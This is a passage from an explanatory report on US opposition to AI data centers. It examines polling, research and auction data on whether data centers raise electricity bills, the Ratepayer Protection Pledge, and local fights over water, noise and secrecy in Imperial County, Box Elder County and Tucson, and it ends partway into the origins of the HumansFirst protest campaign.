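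A summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center provides some evidence against Milltown's explanation. In the survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centers. If pessimists about AI were 40 points more likely to oppose a data center, the 25-point difference in pessimism should have produced a 10-point difference in opposition, all else being equal. The observed difference was 4 points, but the survey divided 1,320 respondents into three groups, so the true difference could be 10 points given sampling error. Heavy users may also have other reasons to object that offset their more positive view of AI. Researchers can test such explanations more directly by randomly varying what they tell respondents about a project.

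## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Energy bills were the most common worry in the Milltown Partners poll, and many more Americans now blamed data centers for them. Heatmap's pollster gave voters about a dozen possible causes of rising electricity prices and asked whether they blamed each one "a lot", "a little" or "not at all". In August 2025, 28% blamed new data centers "a lot", which placed data centers near the bottom of the list. By late May 2026, 53% did, Meyer reported, and data centers had moved to the top.

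According to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026), the share of voters who blame data centers for rising power bills roughly doubled across the parties. It reached 62% among Democrats, 45% among Republicans who do not identify as MAGA and 40% among those who do. Among voters under 35, 67% blamed data centers a lot, compared with 44% of those over 65.

Other questions produced lower figures. In a March 2026 poll for The Center Square (2026), a news service, 15% of voters blamed AI data centers for rising electricity costs, and another 22% said companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits. The outlet added the two shares together, which suggests that each voter gave only one answer. Heatmap's respondents could blame everything on the list. In Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising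 home energy bills* (2026), 43% of adults whose home energy costs had gone up called data centers a major reason, while 64% named utilities wanting to make more money. A quarter were unsure about the role of data centers.

Pew puts the increase in residential electricity prices at 27% between 2021 and 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports a further 6.1% in the year to April 2026. But Heatmap's price tracker shows a 21% rise between November 2020 and November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so the AI boom cannot explain that part. Any effect of data centers is in addition to other costs. Utilities were replacing old equipment, and those in the West were paying for wildfire insurance and buried power lines. Heatmap's *How Extreme Weather Shows Up on Your Electricity Bill* counts at least 18 states where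 utilities pass on disaster-related charges.

### How new demand reaches a bill

A household pays for the electricity it uses, for keeping power plants available for the hours of highest demand, and for the network that delivers the power. A new data center can change the cost of all three.

A data center affects the price of electricity by adding to demand. Grid operators generally use the cheapest power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand rises. In a wholesale market, the last plant needed usually sets the price paid to all of them. A data center that keeps an expensive gas plant running therefore raises the wholesale price for every buyer, including the companies that supply homes.

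Some regions also hold auctions for capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. The largest is run by PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and buys enough capacity to meet it. Winning plants generally receive the same price, whether new or decades old. PJM (2026) bought 138,318 megawatts in its July auction, so each $1 increase in the daily price per megawatt costs customers about $50 million a year.

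Network costs reach customers more slowly, because a utility recovers the money for a new line or substation over decades through rates that regulators approve. Regulators also decide how to divide these costs among customers, often by each customer's share of demand in the grid's busiest hours. Texas uses the peak hour in each of four summer months. Homes run their air conditioners in those hours, while data centers draw nearly the same power all day, so a home can pay more for transmission per kilowatt-hour than a data center.

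Fixed-price retail plans further delay the effect of higher wholesale prices on household bills, because the supplier covers the increase until the plan ends.

Wholesale power in the PJM region cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Energy made up $72.68 of that, transmission $19.88 and capacity $19.61. Retail bills also include local distribution and other charges, so a 10% rise in the wholesale cost raises a household's bill by less than 10%.

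### How the same demand can lower rates

Much of a utility's spending does not depend on how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year. It spends $80 million on plants and lines regardless of sales, and $40 million on fuel, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its average cost is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 100 million kilowatt-hours of annual demand.

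If the existing plants and lines can handle the extra load, the utility spends only another $4 million on fuel, and its average cost falls from 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to 11.3 cents. If it has to build new plants or lines, and each additional kilowatt-hour costs 16 cents in total, it spends another $16 million and the average rises to 12.4 cents. The average falls whenever the new supply costs less than 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

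Households may still pay more or less than the average cost, depending on what the utility charges the data center. If it charges only 3 cents in the first case, the other customers cover the rest of the data center's fuel cost, and their own cost rises to 12.1 cents. If the data center pays the full $16 million in the second case, everyone else's cost stays at 12 cents.

A data center can raise other customers' bills through the wholesale market even if it pays for all of its own power and lines. If the utility buys its power there and the data center pushes up the market price by 1 cent, existing customers owe another $10 million for the same amount of electricity as before.

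Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, argue that new supply has usually cost less than the average rate. They cite a wholesale price of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Northeast between 2014 and 2016, when the average American retail rate was 12 cents. They calculate that building new gas plants would add less than 4 cents, even after a turbine shortage raised construction costs by about 60%. The total is still below 12 cents, so they expect lasting growth in demand to lower average rates wherever utilities can build freely.

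### Rates and data centers from 2015 to 2024

The three economists also tested the idea on data from the 48 contiguous states. A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because developers may look for states with cheap power. States with data centers would then tend to have lower rates even if the data centers had no effect on rates.

They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that influences where data centers are built but should have no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow interstates, and the 1947 planners could not have considered today's power market. Because highways also affect population and economic output, the researchers adjusted for both. They used planned highway length to predict each state's data center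 capacity, then compared the predictions with residential rates.

Watten and colleagues' preferred estimate is that 10% more data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%, though the underlying coefficient of −0.035 implies a cut closer to a third of a percent. They also estimate that data centers cut the average residential customer's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but that figure uses the coefficient for the whole decade. Their separate coefficient for 2019–2024 is −0.017, which would imply a cut of a little under 3%. For a home with a $180 monthly bill, the 6% estimate means savings of about $11 a month, and the lower one about $5.

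The size of the fall is also uncertain because highway length, the paper's instrument, only weakly predicts data center capacity after the paper's adjustments. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8 in the preferred version, and economists commonly want at least 10. Ordinary significance tests can be wrong when an instrument is weak, but a test designed for this problem still ruled out a rise in rates. For 2019–2024 alone, the instrument is much stronger (an F-statistic of 21.6), and the estimated effect is half as large.

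No such test can show that highways affect rates only through data centers. States with more planned interstate may also have attracted warehouses and factories, which help pay for the grid too. Adjusting for economic output only partly corrects for this. The 1947 plan also doesn't change over time, so the study could not use it and also control for every lasting difference between states. The study instead compares states within the same region.

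When Watten and colleagues compared changes from one year to the next, they estimated that data centers had zero effect on electricity rates, with a small margin of error. They suggest that savings take time to appear. Another possible explanation is that data centers made no difference and the larger estimates came from long-standing differences between states. In every version of the analysis, having more data centers did not make a state's rates rise faster, but the evidence that it lowered them is weaker.

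The method could also miss costs that cross state lines. If a data center in Virginia raises wholesale prices in New Jersey, New Jersey's rates go up and Virginia's look low by comparison. The paper's test for effects on neighboring states cannot rule this out, because highway length predicted almost nothing in that test (an F-statistic of 0.7).

Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. Utilities earn money by building for new customers, so they benefit from a finding that growth lowers rates. The method therefore deserves close examination, and the paper contains enough detail for that, including the weak instrument and the zero result.

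The most important limit is the date. The data end in 2024, and PJM's higher capacity prices began to reach customers in June 2025.

### Capacity prices in the PJM region

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, lists the prices from PJM's last five main auctions. The table shows these prices next to Monitoring Analytics' figures for the data center demand in PJM's forecasts.

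| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Data centers in the peak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | 7,927 megawatts |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | 11,993 megawatts |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | 17,071 megawatts |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | 21,470 megawatts |

The price rose ninefold in a single auction and later reached a record $333.44 in December 2025. Temporary caps held down prices in the last three auctions, so the small drop in July 2026 does not mean the shortage had eased.

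Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction, and $29.4 billion (46%) of the charges from the last four auctions. Much of this money pays for forecast demand. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that data centers added $6.5 billion to the cost of the December 2025 auction, and that about $6.2 billion of this was for data centers that had not been built yet. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid for the capacity without gaining large new users to share the cost of the grid.

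So far the effect on bills is noticeable but moderate. The monitor calculates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale cost in the first half of 2026 through capacity charges alone. If suppliers passed that on evenly, a home using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $13 more a month. Actual amounts vary because some utilities own their power plants and others buy under long contracts. The charge will probably grow. The $269.92 price applied for five of those six months, but the price has been 22% higher since June 2026, and the auctions have already fixed prices until mid-2029.

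The $11.11 excludes any effect on energy or transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) noted when it reported a similar figure for the first seven months. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, says data centers have raised those costs too, but the monitor's slides include no estimate of the increases.

The wholesale cost of power on the largest US grid rose 76% in the first quarter, from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour, but household bills did not rise by that much. January distorted the quarterly figure, since energy cost nearly three times as much that month as in December. News reports in May gave a more dramatic impression. *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Energy Connects, said prices had jumped 76% "due to rampant demand from data centers".

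Over the first half, PJM's wholesale cost rose by $38 per megawatt-hour from a year earlier. Energy accounted for $23 of the increase and capacity for $13. The $11.11 that the monitor traces to data centers is at most 29% of the rise. Data centers may also have caused some of the energy increase, but the available figures do not support attributing all of it to them. The monitor nonetheless says the effects on customers "have been very large and are not reversible", according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026).

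Others put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to its own energy model. Their argument is compatible with the monitor's because, when supply is tight, a small change in either demand or the auction's rules can change the price a lot. Either removing the data centers or fixing the model could therefore save billions, but the two estimates can't be added together.

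### A model of Texas in 2030

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed 371 Texas data center projects, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, at their reported locations on a model of the state's grid.

The model first finds the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and transmission lines that can serve everyone, once with the data centers and once without. The difference in wholesale prices between the two runs is the data centers' effect on the market. A second, more detailed model simulates the failure of one line or transformer after another and counts the upgrades needed to keep the grid from overloading. The researchers then divide the cost of those upgrades among customers according to their demand at the four summer peaks.

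When the model uses 2023 weather, the data centers raise residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents, or 68%, and transmission charges for the other 0.52 cents. A home using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $20 more (1,200 × 1.64 cents). The table applies the same arithmetic to other versions of the model.

| Version of the Texas model | Added cents per kilowatt-hour | Added monthly cost |
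|---|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 | $20 |
| Range across the weather of 2019–2023 | 1.28–2.26 | $15–27 |
| Developers can build gas plants beside data centers | 0.92 | $11 |
| Data centers excluded when dividing transmission costs | 1.87 | $22 |

The third row shows how much a power plant's location matters. Power from a plant beside a data center does not have to cross a crowded part of the grid, and most of the savings come from lower wholesale prices.

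The model includes only the transmission upgrades that the data centers make necessary, which cost $2.7 billion a year. Under the main rule for dividing this cost, the data centers pay about $0.8 billion and other customers pay the rest.

Some of the assumptions probably make the estimated increase too large. The researchers assume that every announced project opens and that none runs on a private power supply. About 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts were already operating, so part of the increase is already in today's prices. The researchers also divide up only the cost of new transmission, which leaves out any savings to households when data centers start paying toward existing lines, the benefit Watten and colleagues emphasize.

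The treatment of shortages lowers the main estimate in most of the weather years tested. The estimate ignores the part of any price above $5,000 per megawatt-hour, although new plants in the model earn back much of their cost in the few hours when prices go that high. When the researchers imitated the Texas grid operator's rule for pricing shortages, the wholesale part fell to 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but rose to between 2.34 and 2.89 cents with the weather of the four earlier years. Adding the model's transmission charges gives roughly $33 to $42 a month for those four years, about twice the headline figure.

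The wholesale model reproduces average prices well, giving $37.50 per megawatt-hour for May to October 2021, when the real average was $37.00. It is less reliable for brief price spikes, which matter a lot in Texas. It also omits winter, so multiplying $20 by twelve would not give a sound annual figure. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as modeled impacts, not forecasts of actual bills.

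### Why rates could fall before 2025 and rise afterward

The two studies are compatible because they cover different conditions. American electricity demand shrank by an average of 0.3% a year between 2014 and 2020, so many utilities had spare capacity for new customers. Most data centers of that period probably resembled the first case in the example of the utility with an average cost of 12 cents, in which existing plants and lines could handle the load.

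Watten and colleagues count 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity added in the contiguous United States over the ten years to 2024, but the Texas scenario adds about 31 gigawatts in that state alone by 2030. Demand on that scale uses up spare capacity, and utilities then have to build quickly while competing with many other buyers for equipment.

Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if new supply becomes more expensive than the existing average. They point to a backlog of gas turbine orders, scarce transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects, all of which raise the cost of new supply. They also warn that if a utility builds for data centers that never come, it has to spread the cost over fewer kilowatt-hours.

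Some of the increase could be temporary. If power plant construction catches up with demand and the new plants are cheap to run, wholesale prices may fall, and data centers would keep paying part of the cost of the grid. Households would still have paid the higher prices in the meantime, and neither study estimates how long prices would take to fall.

The effect on bills also depends on where someone lives. Residential rates in Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, rose at about the average pace through 2024, while California had the largest increase of any state and relatively little data center growth. In the PJM region, the auction results are good evidence that data centers have raised costs since 2025. Nationally, USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* concludes that most Americans are probably not paying enormously more because of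 AI, "at least not yet". The public is therefore partly right to blame data centers, but many people who blame them "a lot" live in places where other causes have mattered more.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Trump administration's main answer on household electricity bills is a promise from technology companies. On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs, Utility Dive reported. Watten and colleagues counted seven signatories.

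Heatmap describes the Ratepayer Protection Pledge as a voluntary agreement by the companies to pay the full cost of connecting data centers to the grid, while the Washington Examiner describes it as a commitment to secure their own power. Regulators cannot enforce a voluntary pledge unless a company's promise also appears in a contract or an approved rate, and the pledge does not cover developers that did not sign it.

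The Texas model gives a rough estimate of how much each promise would reduce the increase in bills if every developer kept it. Paying for all the transmission upgrades would remove 0.52 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 1.12 cents that comes from wholesale prices would remain, so the home using 1,200 kilowatt-hours would still pay about $13 more a month. If developers also built gas plants beside their data centers, the increase would fall to less than $6 a month. The promise to bring new power would therefore save households more than the promise to pay for connections. Buying the output of an existing plant would not help, because it leaves less power for everyone else.

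Bowring says companies in the PJM region cannot keep the pledge under the current rules. A data center can pay its own capacity charges in full and still raise the auction price for everyone else. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and wants PJM to hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts for those that cannot. This would remove data centers' demand, and the uncertainty about how large it will be, from the auction that sets prices for households.

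Oregon and Vermont have passed rules to protect ratepayers from the cost of data centers, and Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for large new customers. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a minimum bill or long-term contract can require a data center to pay even if it uses less power than it planned. These terms do little to limit wholesale prices, which are set in regional markets.

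PJM has moved more slowly. It proposed a one-time "backstop" purchase of extra power to fill the shortfall that data centers were creating. The plan depended on states protecting their retail customers from having costs shifted onto them (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then postponed the purchase, which it had meant to begin on September 30 (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

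In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next main auction, due in December, until it had removed data centers from the demand forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

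## Water, noise and secret deals in local disputes

A data center can raise electricity prices for households hundreds of miles away, but its noise and exhaust mostly affect people nearby. They may also share a water supply with it and may learn about the project only after officials have agreed to much of it. These complaints combined in three disputes in the dry West: in Imperial County, California; Box Elder County, Utah; and Tucson, Arizona.

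### How cooling uses water

A data center's water use depends mostly on how it releases its heat outdoors. In an evaporative system, warm water trickles down inside a cooling tower while fans draw air through the tower. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest so it can be reused in the building. The vapor does not return to the local water system. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some and replace it.

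A developer who promises a closed-loop system may be describing only the indoor part. The site still evaporates water if the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower, but it needs very little water if the loop uses a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. Dry systems need extra electricity, especially in hot weather, when the outside air absorbs heat less easily.

A data center that uses more electricity to avoid evaporative cooling may move some of its water use to the power plants that supply it. Many plants use steam to drive a turbine and then evaporate water to cool the steam. A modern gas plant with cooling towers typically consumes about 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour, while wind turbines and solar panels use almost none.

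### Imperial County, California

Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer and developer based near Los Angeles, wants to build a 330-megawatt AI data center in Imperial County, a farming region on the Mexican border. At about 950,000 square feet, it would be the largest in California. State Senator Steve Padilla has said it could use almost twice as much electricity as the whole county used in 2024, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026).

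Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, first planned to cool the computers with treated wastewater from the cities of Imperial and El Centro. Both cities backed out in late 2025. In February 2026 his law firm still promised on its website that the project would "not touch a single drop of the Colorado River", the valley's only source of fresh water. In June the company sued the Imperial Irrigation District, the local water and power utility, for river water (KPBS, *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River*, 2026). The company called this a last resort.

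Opponents worried about water, air quality and strain on a grid that already had frequent outages. Francisco Leal, an engineer who lives next to the site, told KPBS (2026), "We've always been told to conserve." At an April hearing with four hours of divided testimony, supporters hoped for an economic boost in a county with some of the state's highest unemployment (E&E News, *Huge data center project advances in Southern California*).

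After that hearing, the county supervisors voted 4–1 to merge the site's parcels. County planners said this was the only step at which the county had any discretion over the project, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). The main opposition group called itself Not in My Backyard Imperial.

In a suit against the county, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing said it had added setbacks, a sound berm and buffers around equipment, and had offered to move the data center. It also promised jobs and tax revenue.

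The supervisors changed course in June and halted new data centers for 45 days. In July they extended the moratorium by ten and a half months. Rucci objected that such measures are for emergencies. "Moratoriums are not there as a planning tool," he told Brennan (2026) in *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center*.

Each side then lost in court. In early September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the project's approval and ruled that the county had illegally shielded it from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). Later that month, the court rejected the moratorium because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

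The supervisors voted for another temporary freeze on October 6, and two of them pressed for a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). Calexico, a city in the same county, had voted for its own ban in September. Meyers (2026), in *‘I don't trust them’*, found residents of both parties carrying their anger into local elections. The project still needs an environmental review, a way past the freeze and a source of water before it can go ahead.

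### The Imperial request beside a farm and a town

News reports usually put the request for river water at 260 million gallons a year, but the company applied for 880 acre-feet. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so the request was for about 287 million gallons, the figure in TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026).

The lower number may come from a neighboring 160-acre farm that the company controls and has offered to stop irrigating. According to Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief*, the farm has used an average of 803.7 acre-feet (262 million gallons) of water a year over ten years. The table compares the request with water use by the farm, nearby residents and a group of data centers in Oregon.

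| Annual water use | Acre-feet | Million gallons |
|---|---|---|
| The data center's request | 880 | 287 |
| The neighboring 160-acre farm, on average | 804 | 262 |
| 7,300 residents of Imperial County | 798 | 260 |
| 22,000 residents, about the population of the city of Imperial, at the same rate | 2,400 | 780 |
| Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021 | 1,090 | 355 |

The data center would use about 10% more water than the farm, and more than a third as much as the city's residents. The company argues that retiring the farm means no net new demand on the river. That is close to true, but the farm's average use is 76 acre-feet less than the data center's request. The company would cover the gap with water assigned to two small parcels on the site. It says the larger parcel is eligible for water but doesn't say it receives any, so using that parcel's share could add a little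 to total demand. Irrigation runoff also helps feed the shrinking Salton Sea, unlike water that evaporates from a cooling tower.

The request for 880 acre-feet of water also implies that the company expects either to run the site far below full power or to use dry cooling for most of the heat. A gallon of evaporating water carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 880 acre-feet, or 287 million gallons, could remove roughly 720 million kilowatt-hours. A 330-megawatt site running at full power all year would give off about 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours, around four times as much. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would take about 3,500 acre-feet.

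The power plants supplying the site could use more water than the site itself. If all the electricity came from gas plants with cooling towers, those plants would consume about 580 million gallons a year at full load, twice the amount the company wants from the district. Plants elsewhere might not draw on the Colorado River, so their water use would add to the project's total but might not reduce Imperial's supply.

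### Is that a small amount?

The company says its request is 0.0284% of the irrigation district's yearly entitlement of 3.1 million acre-feet. The arithmetic is right, but the company also says that 97% of the district's water goes to farms. The data center would use an amount equal to about 1% of the 3% that goes to cities.

National figures support the industry's argument that data centers use little water compared with other industries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. According to the US Geological Survey, American farms withdrew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, or 17 billion gallons about every three and a half hours. Rogers and colleagues cite a forecast that data centers' consumption will rise 170% between 2023 and 2030. That would bring it to about 46 billion gallons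 a year, less than farms withdrew in half a day.

National totals don't show how data centers affect a single town's water supply. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's data centers in The Dalles, a city of 16,000, used about a quarter of the city's water in 2021. They used 355 million gallons, only 24% more than the Imperial request, which is a tiny fraction of that district's supply. The local effect depends on how much water the system can spare and how much its treatment plants and pipes can handle. Rogers and colleagues explain that a data center can bring sudden, concentrated demand that a utility did not plan for, and that residents may pay for the upgrades through higher water rates.

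Evaporative cooling also tends to need the most water on the hottest days, when homes and farms use more too. Annual averages don't show that peak. A dry place can have enough water over a year and still struggle to supply a new customer in July.

In Imperial, however, the district had enough water for the project when it refused the company's request. It had reserved 25,000 acre-feet a year for possible nonfarm projects, and 18,620 acre-feet of that was still available. The company's request would have taken less than 5% of the remainder. According to the company, the district's only reason for refusing was a rule against new connections near a city's treated supply. The district told the company to ask the City of Imperial for service, although the city was suing to stop the project.

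Others still had claims on the water. The Colorado River had fallen to dangerously low levels in 2026, and although one applicant's use looks trivial, the total could grow if many others followed. Residents whom officials had urged to save water could also reasonably object to a new industrial user, even one that used no more than a farm.

Companies make water use look smaller or larger by choosing different measures. Amazon reports that its data centers worldwide withdraw 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing load. The Imperial request works out to about 0.38 liters, about three times Amazon's average, even if the site ran at full power and all its electricity went to the computers. Residents can't tell from either figure how much water a site will draw from their own supply.

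### Box Elder County and Tucson

In Box Elder County, Utah, a project tied to the television investor Kevin O'Leary came to a county commission vote in May 2026. The state decides who may use the water, even when the county has ruled on the land. The project's water application, which would have shifted irrigation water to industrial use, drew nearly 3,900 public protests, Fortune reported.

The plan resembled the Imperial offer to retire a farm. Such a transfer does not necessarily increase the total amount of water people take, but it changes who benefits. An irrigated field supports farm work and may return some water to streams and the ground. The number of protests reflects how strongly people objected, but it does not establish how much water the project would have used or whether the transfer would have harmed other users.

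The developer Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a data center complex on about 290 acres outside Tucson. The Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 in June 2025 to sell and rezone the land. To get city water, the developer needed Tucson to annex the site. It planned to start with drinking water, then build a pipeline and switch to reclaimed wastewater.

Residents objected to the project's water use in a desert city, its power demand and the secrecy around it. County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the supervisors voted before the public knew who would use the buildings. Reporters later found a county document that named Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services.

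The Tucson City Council unanimously rejected the project in August 2025. Beale then redesigned the data center around air cooling, so it no longer needed a large water supply from the city, and kept working with the county and the electric utility. Arizona regulators approved a power supply agreement that December.

The council's vote saved the city's water but did not stop the project. Air cooling increases the project's electricity demand, which residents had also objected to.

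### Noise, exhaust and farmland

Data center fans, chillers and generators can run close to homes day and night. GBH (2026) reported that residents of Lowell, Massachusetts, have brought a class-action suit over noise from Markley's data center, on the 14-acre site of a former spaghetti factory. The suit does not establish how loud the site is.

Noise from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and barriers block some of it, so the setbacks and berm that Rucci's company added in Imperial should help. Whether they would help enough depends on the equipment and on how quiet the neighborhood is at night. A low hum can also bother people even when the average sound level looks acceptable.

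Air pollution from generators depends on whether they provide backup or everyday power. Backup units normally run during tests and outages. Gas turbines that supply a data center full time can emit nitrogen oxides year-round, and these gases contribute to ozone and fine particles. The Imperial plan includes gas generators for emergencies and batteries for backup, according to Imperial County's *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026).

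Opponents in Imperial pointed to the valley's high rates of childhood asthma. Those rates are a good reason to study any new source of pollution, but they do not measure what the data center would add. The five supervisors who voted on the data center also make up the board of the county's air pollution district. Padilla proposed a broader board of ten local members.

The AI company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, to power its Colossus data center. Short-term air tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, objected that the tests had left out ozone. A few days of sampling cannot establish the long-term effects of turbines that run for years, and a regional pollutant such as ozone is hard to trace to one site.

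The Imperial data center site covers 75 acres of former farm and industrial land. Under its water plan, the company would also retire the 160-acre farm next door, which would account for most of the farmland lost. Together they cover 235 acres, about three times the area of the data center site alone. The effect on the valley's total harvest would be small.

### Secrecy and speed

Before sharing details of a project, developers often ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement can keep the company's name out of public discussion while the company compares sites, negotiates for land and tries to stay ahead of competitors. Officials may then discuss the project under a code name. By the time residents learn what the project is, the company may have bought the land or an option to buy it, and the officials may already support the plan.

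Companies have a commercial reason for some of this secrecy, since landowners could raise their prices if they knew who was buying. That reason is weaker for information about a public water supply. In The Dalles, Google paid for the city's lawsuit against a newspaper that had requested the company's water figures. Google argued that the figures were a trade secret, but without them residents could hardly judge how their water was being used.

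Disputes over records have also reached the courts in Minnesota. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which sued over a project in Pine Island and won a restraining order, said the city had not released all the public documents the group had requested, according to MPR News (2026). The group lost a separate case in Lakeville, where a judge upheld an environmental review that did not name a project. The group suspected a data center, but the city said no specific user or project existed.

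In Imperial, the complaint about secrecy was more about the approval process than nondisclosure agreements. The county treated the data center as already allowed "by right" under its zoning. Officials check such a project against fixed rules rather than weighing its merits, so they can approve much of it without a public hearing or an environmental review. A KPBS reporter said in *Data center developer sues over access to Colorado River water* that Rucci had looked specifically for industrial land where he could avoid an in-depth review.

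The reporter also said that county officials at first answered few questions. Padilla's office had trouble getting answers too. The City of Imperial told the court that it did not oppose responsible data centers that went through a "robust and transparent public process". City Manager Dennis Morita cited the project's scale and the county's speed as reasons for suing and told KPBS (2025) that residents should have a voice.

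A company representative responded that the zoning allowing data centers dated from 2017 and also permitted 225 other uses, some with greater effects. A landowner who follows the published rules can fairly expect officials to apply them. The company also says it spent eight months arranging the wastewater deal with the city before the city withdrew, so the city government knew about the project well before it sued.

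Even so, residents had reason to feel that officials had disregarded the one formal pause they were offered. In December 2025 the planning commission voted 5–2 for the parcel merger, which needed six votes to pass. It then voted 7–0 to postpone the decision until the developer, the two cities and the community had held workshops, according to Imperial County (2026). The company appealed, and the supervisors approved the merger in April.

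The court overturned that approval five months later and ordered the review that the county had skipped. The company also sued local officials, journalists and activist groups, which gave opponents another reason to distrust it.

### What Reddit users objected to

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, November 2026) suggests that people elsewhere also object to the process. The researchers collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and more than 100,000 comments, dating from before 2024 to January 2026, and used a language model to label each post as for, against or neutral.

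The researchers then grouped 243 posts against data centers by argument. The largest group, 104 posts (43%), was about water, electricity and other scarce resources. The second largest, 83 posts (34%), was about community resistance and secrecy. Another 13% called for political action such as a moratorium, and 8% were about corporate accountability.

The second group combined distrust of officials with worries about the grid, so its size does not show that a third of opponents object mainly to secrecy. Its most common words included "power", "electricity", "city" and "tax". The example the researchers quote is about New Brunswick, where officials were courting a 400-megawatt data center while warning of power shortages. The writer objected to that contradiction as much as to any secrecy.

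The method also helped create the category about community resistance. The researchers told the model to label news of a rejected data center as "against" even if the poster gave no opinion, and such posts would naturally end up in that category. The software also sorted the model's short explanations of its labels rather than the original posts, so the groups partly reflect how the model summarized people's arguments.

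Two human reviewers checked a sample of 300 posts. The model's output matched their judgments fairly well, though less closely than the reviewers' judgments matched each other. The bigger limits are that Reddit users do not represent the communities near data centers, and that the posts end before the sharp rise in opposition in spring 2026.

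## The nationwide day of protest called by HumansFirst

The disputes in Imperial County, Box Elder County and Tucson each began with a particular project. On July 18, 2026, Humans First ("HumansFirst" in Reuters) tried to turn such disputes into a national campaign with a day of protest across the United States. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) describes the day as the first nationwide effort to channel anger at AI construction.

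HumansFirst called itself conservative, but it had started only months earlier as a nonpartisan campaign about AI. Many of the people who protested under its name were local residents who knew little about the group, and some were on the left.

### How Humans First began

By May 2025, Joe Allen, a technology writer who worked on Steve Bannon's right-wing program *War Room*, was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First." That summer he began discussing a new organization with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

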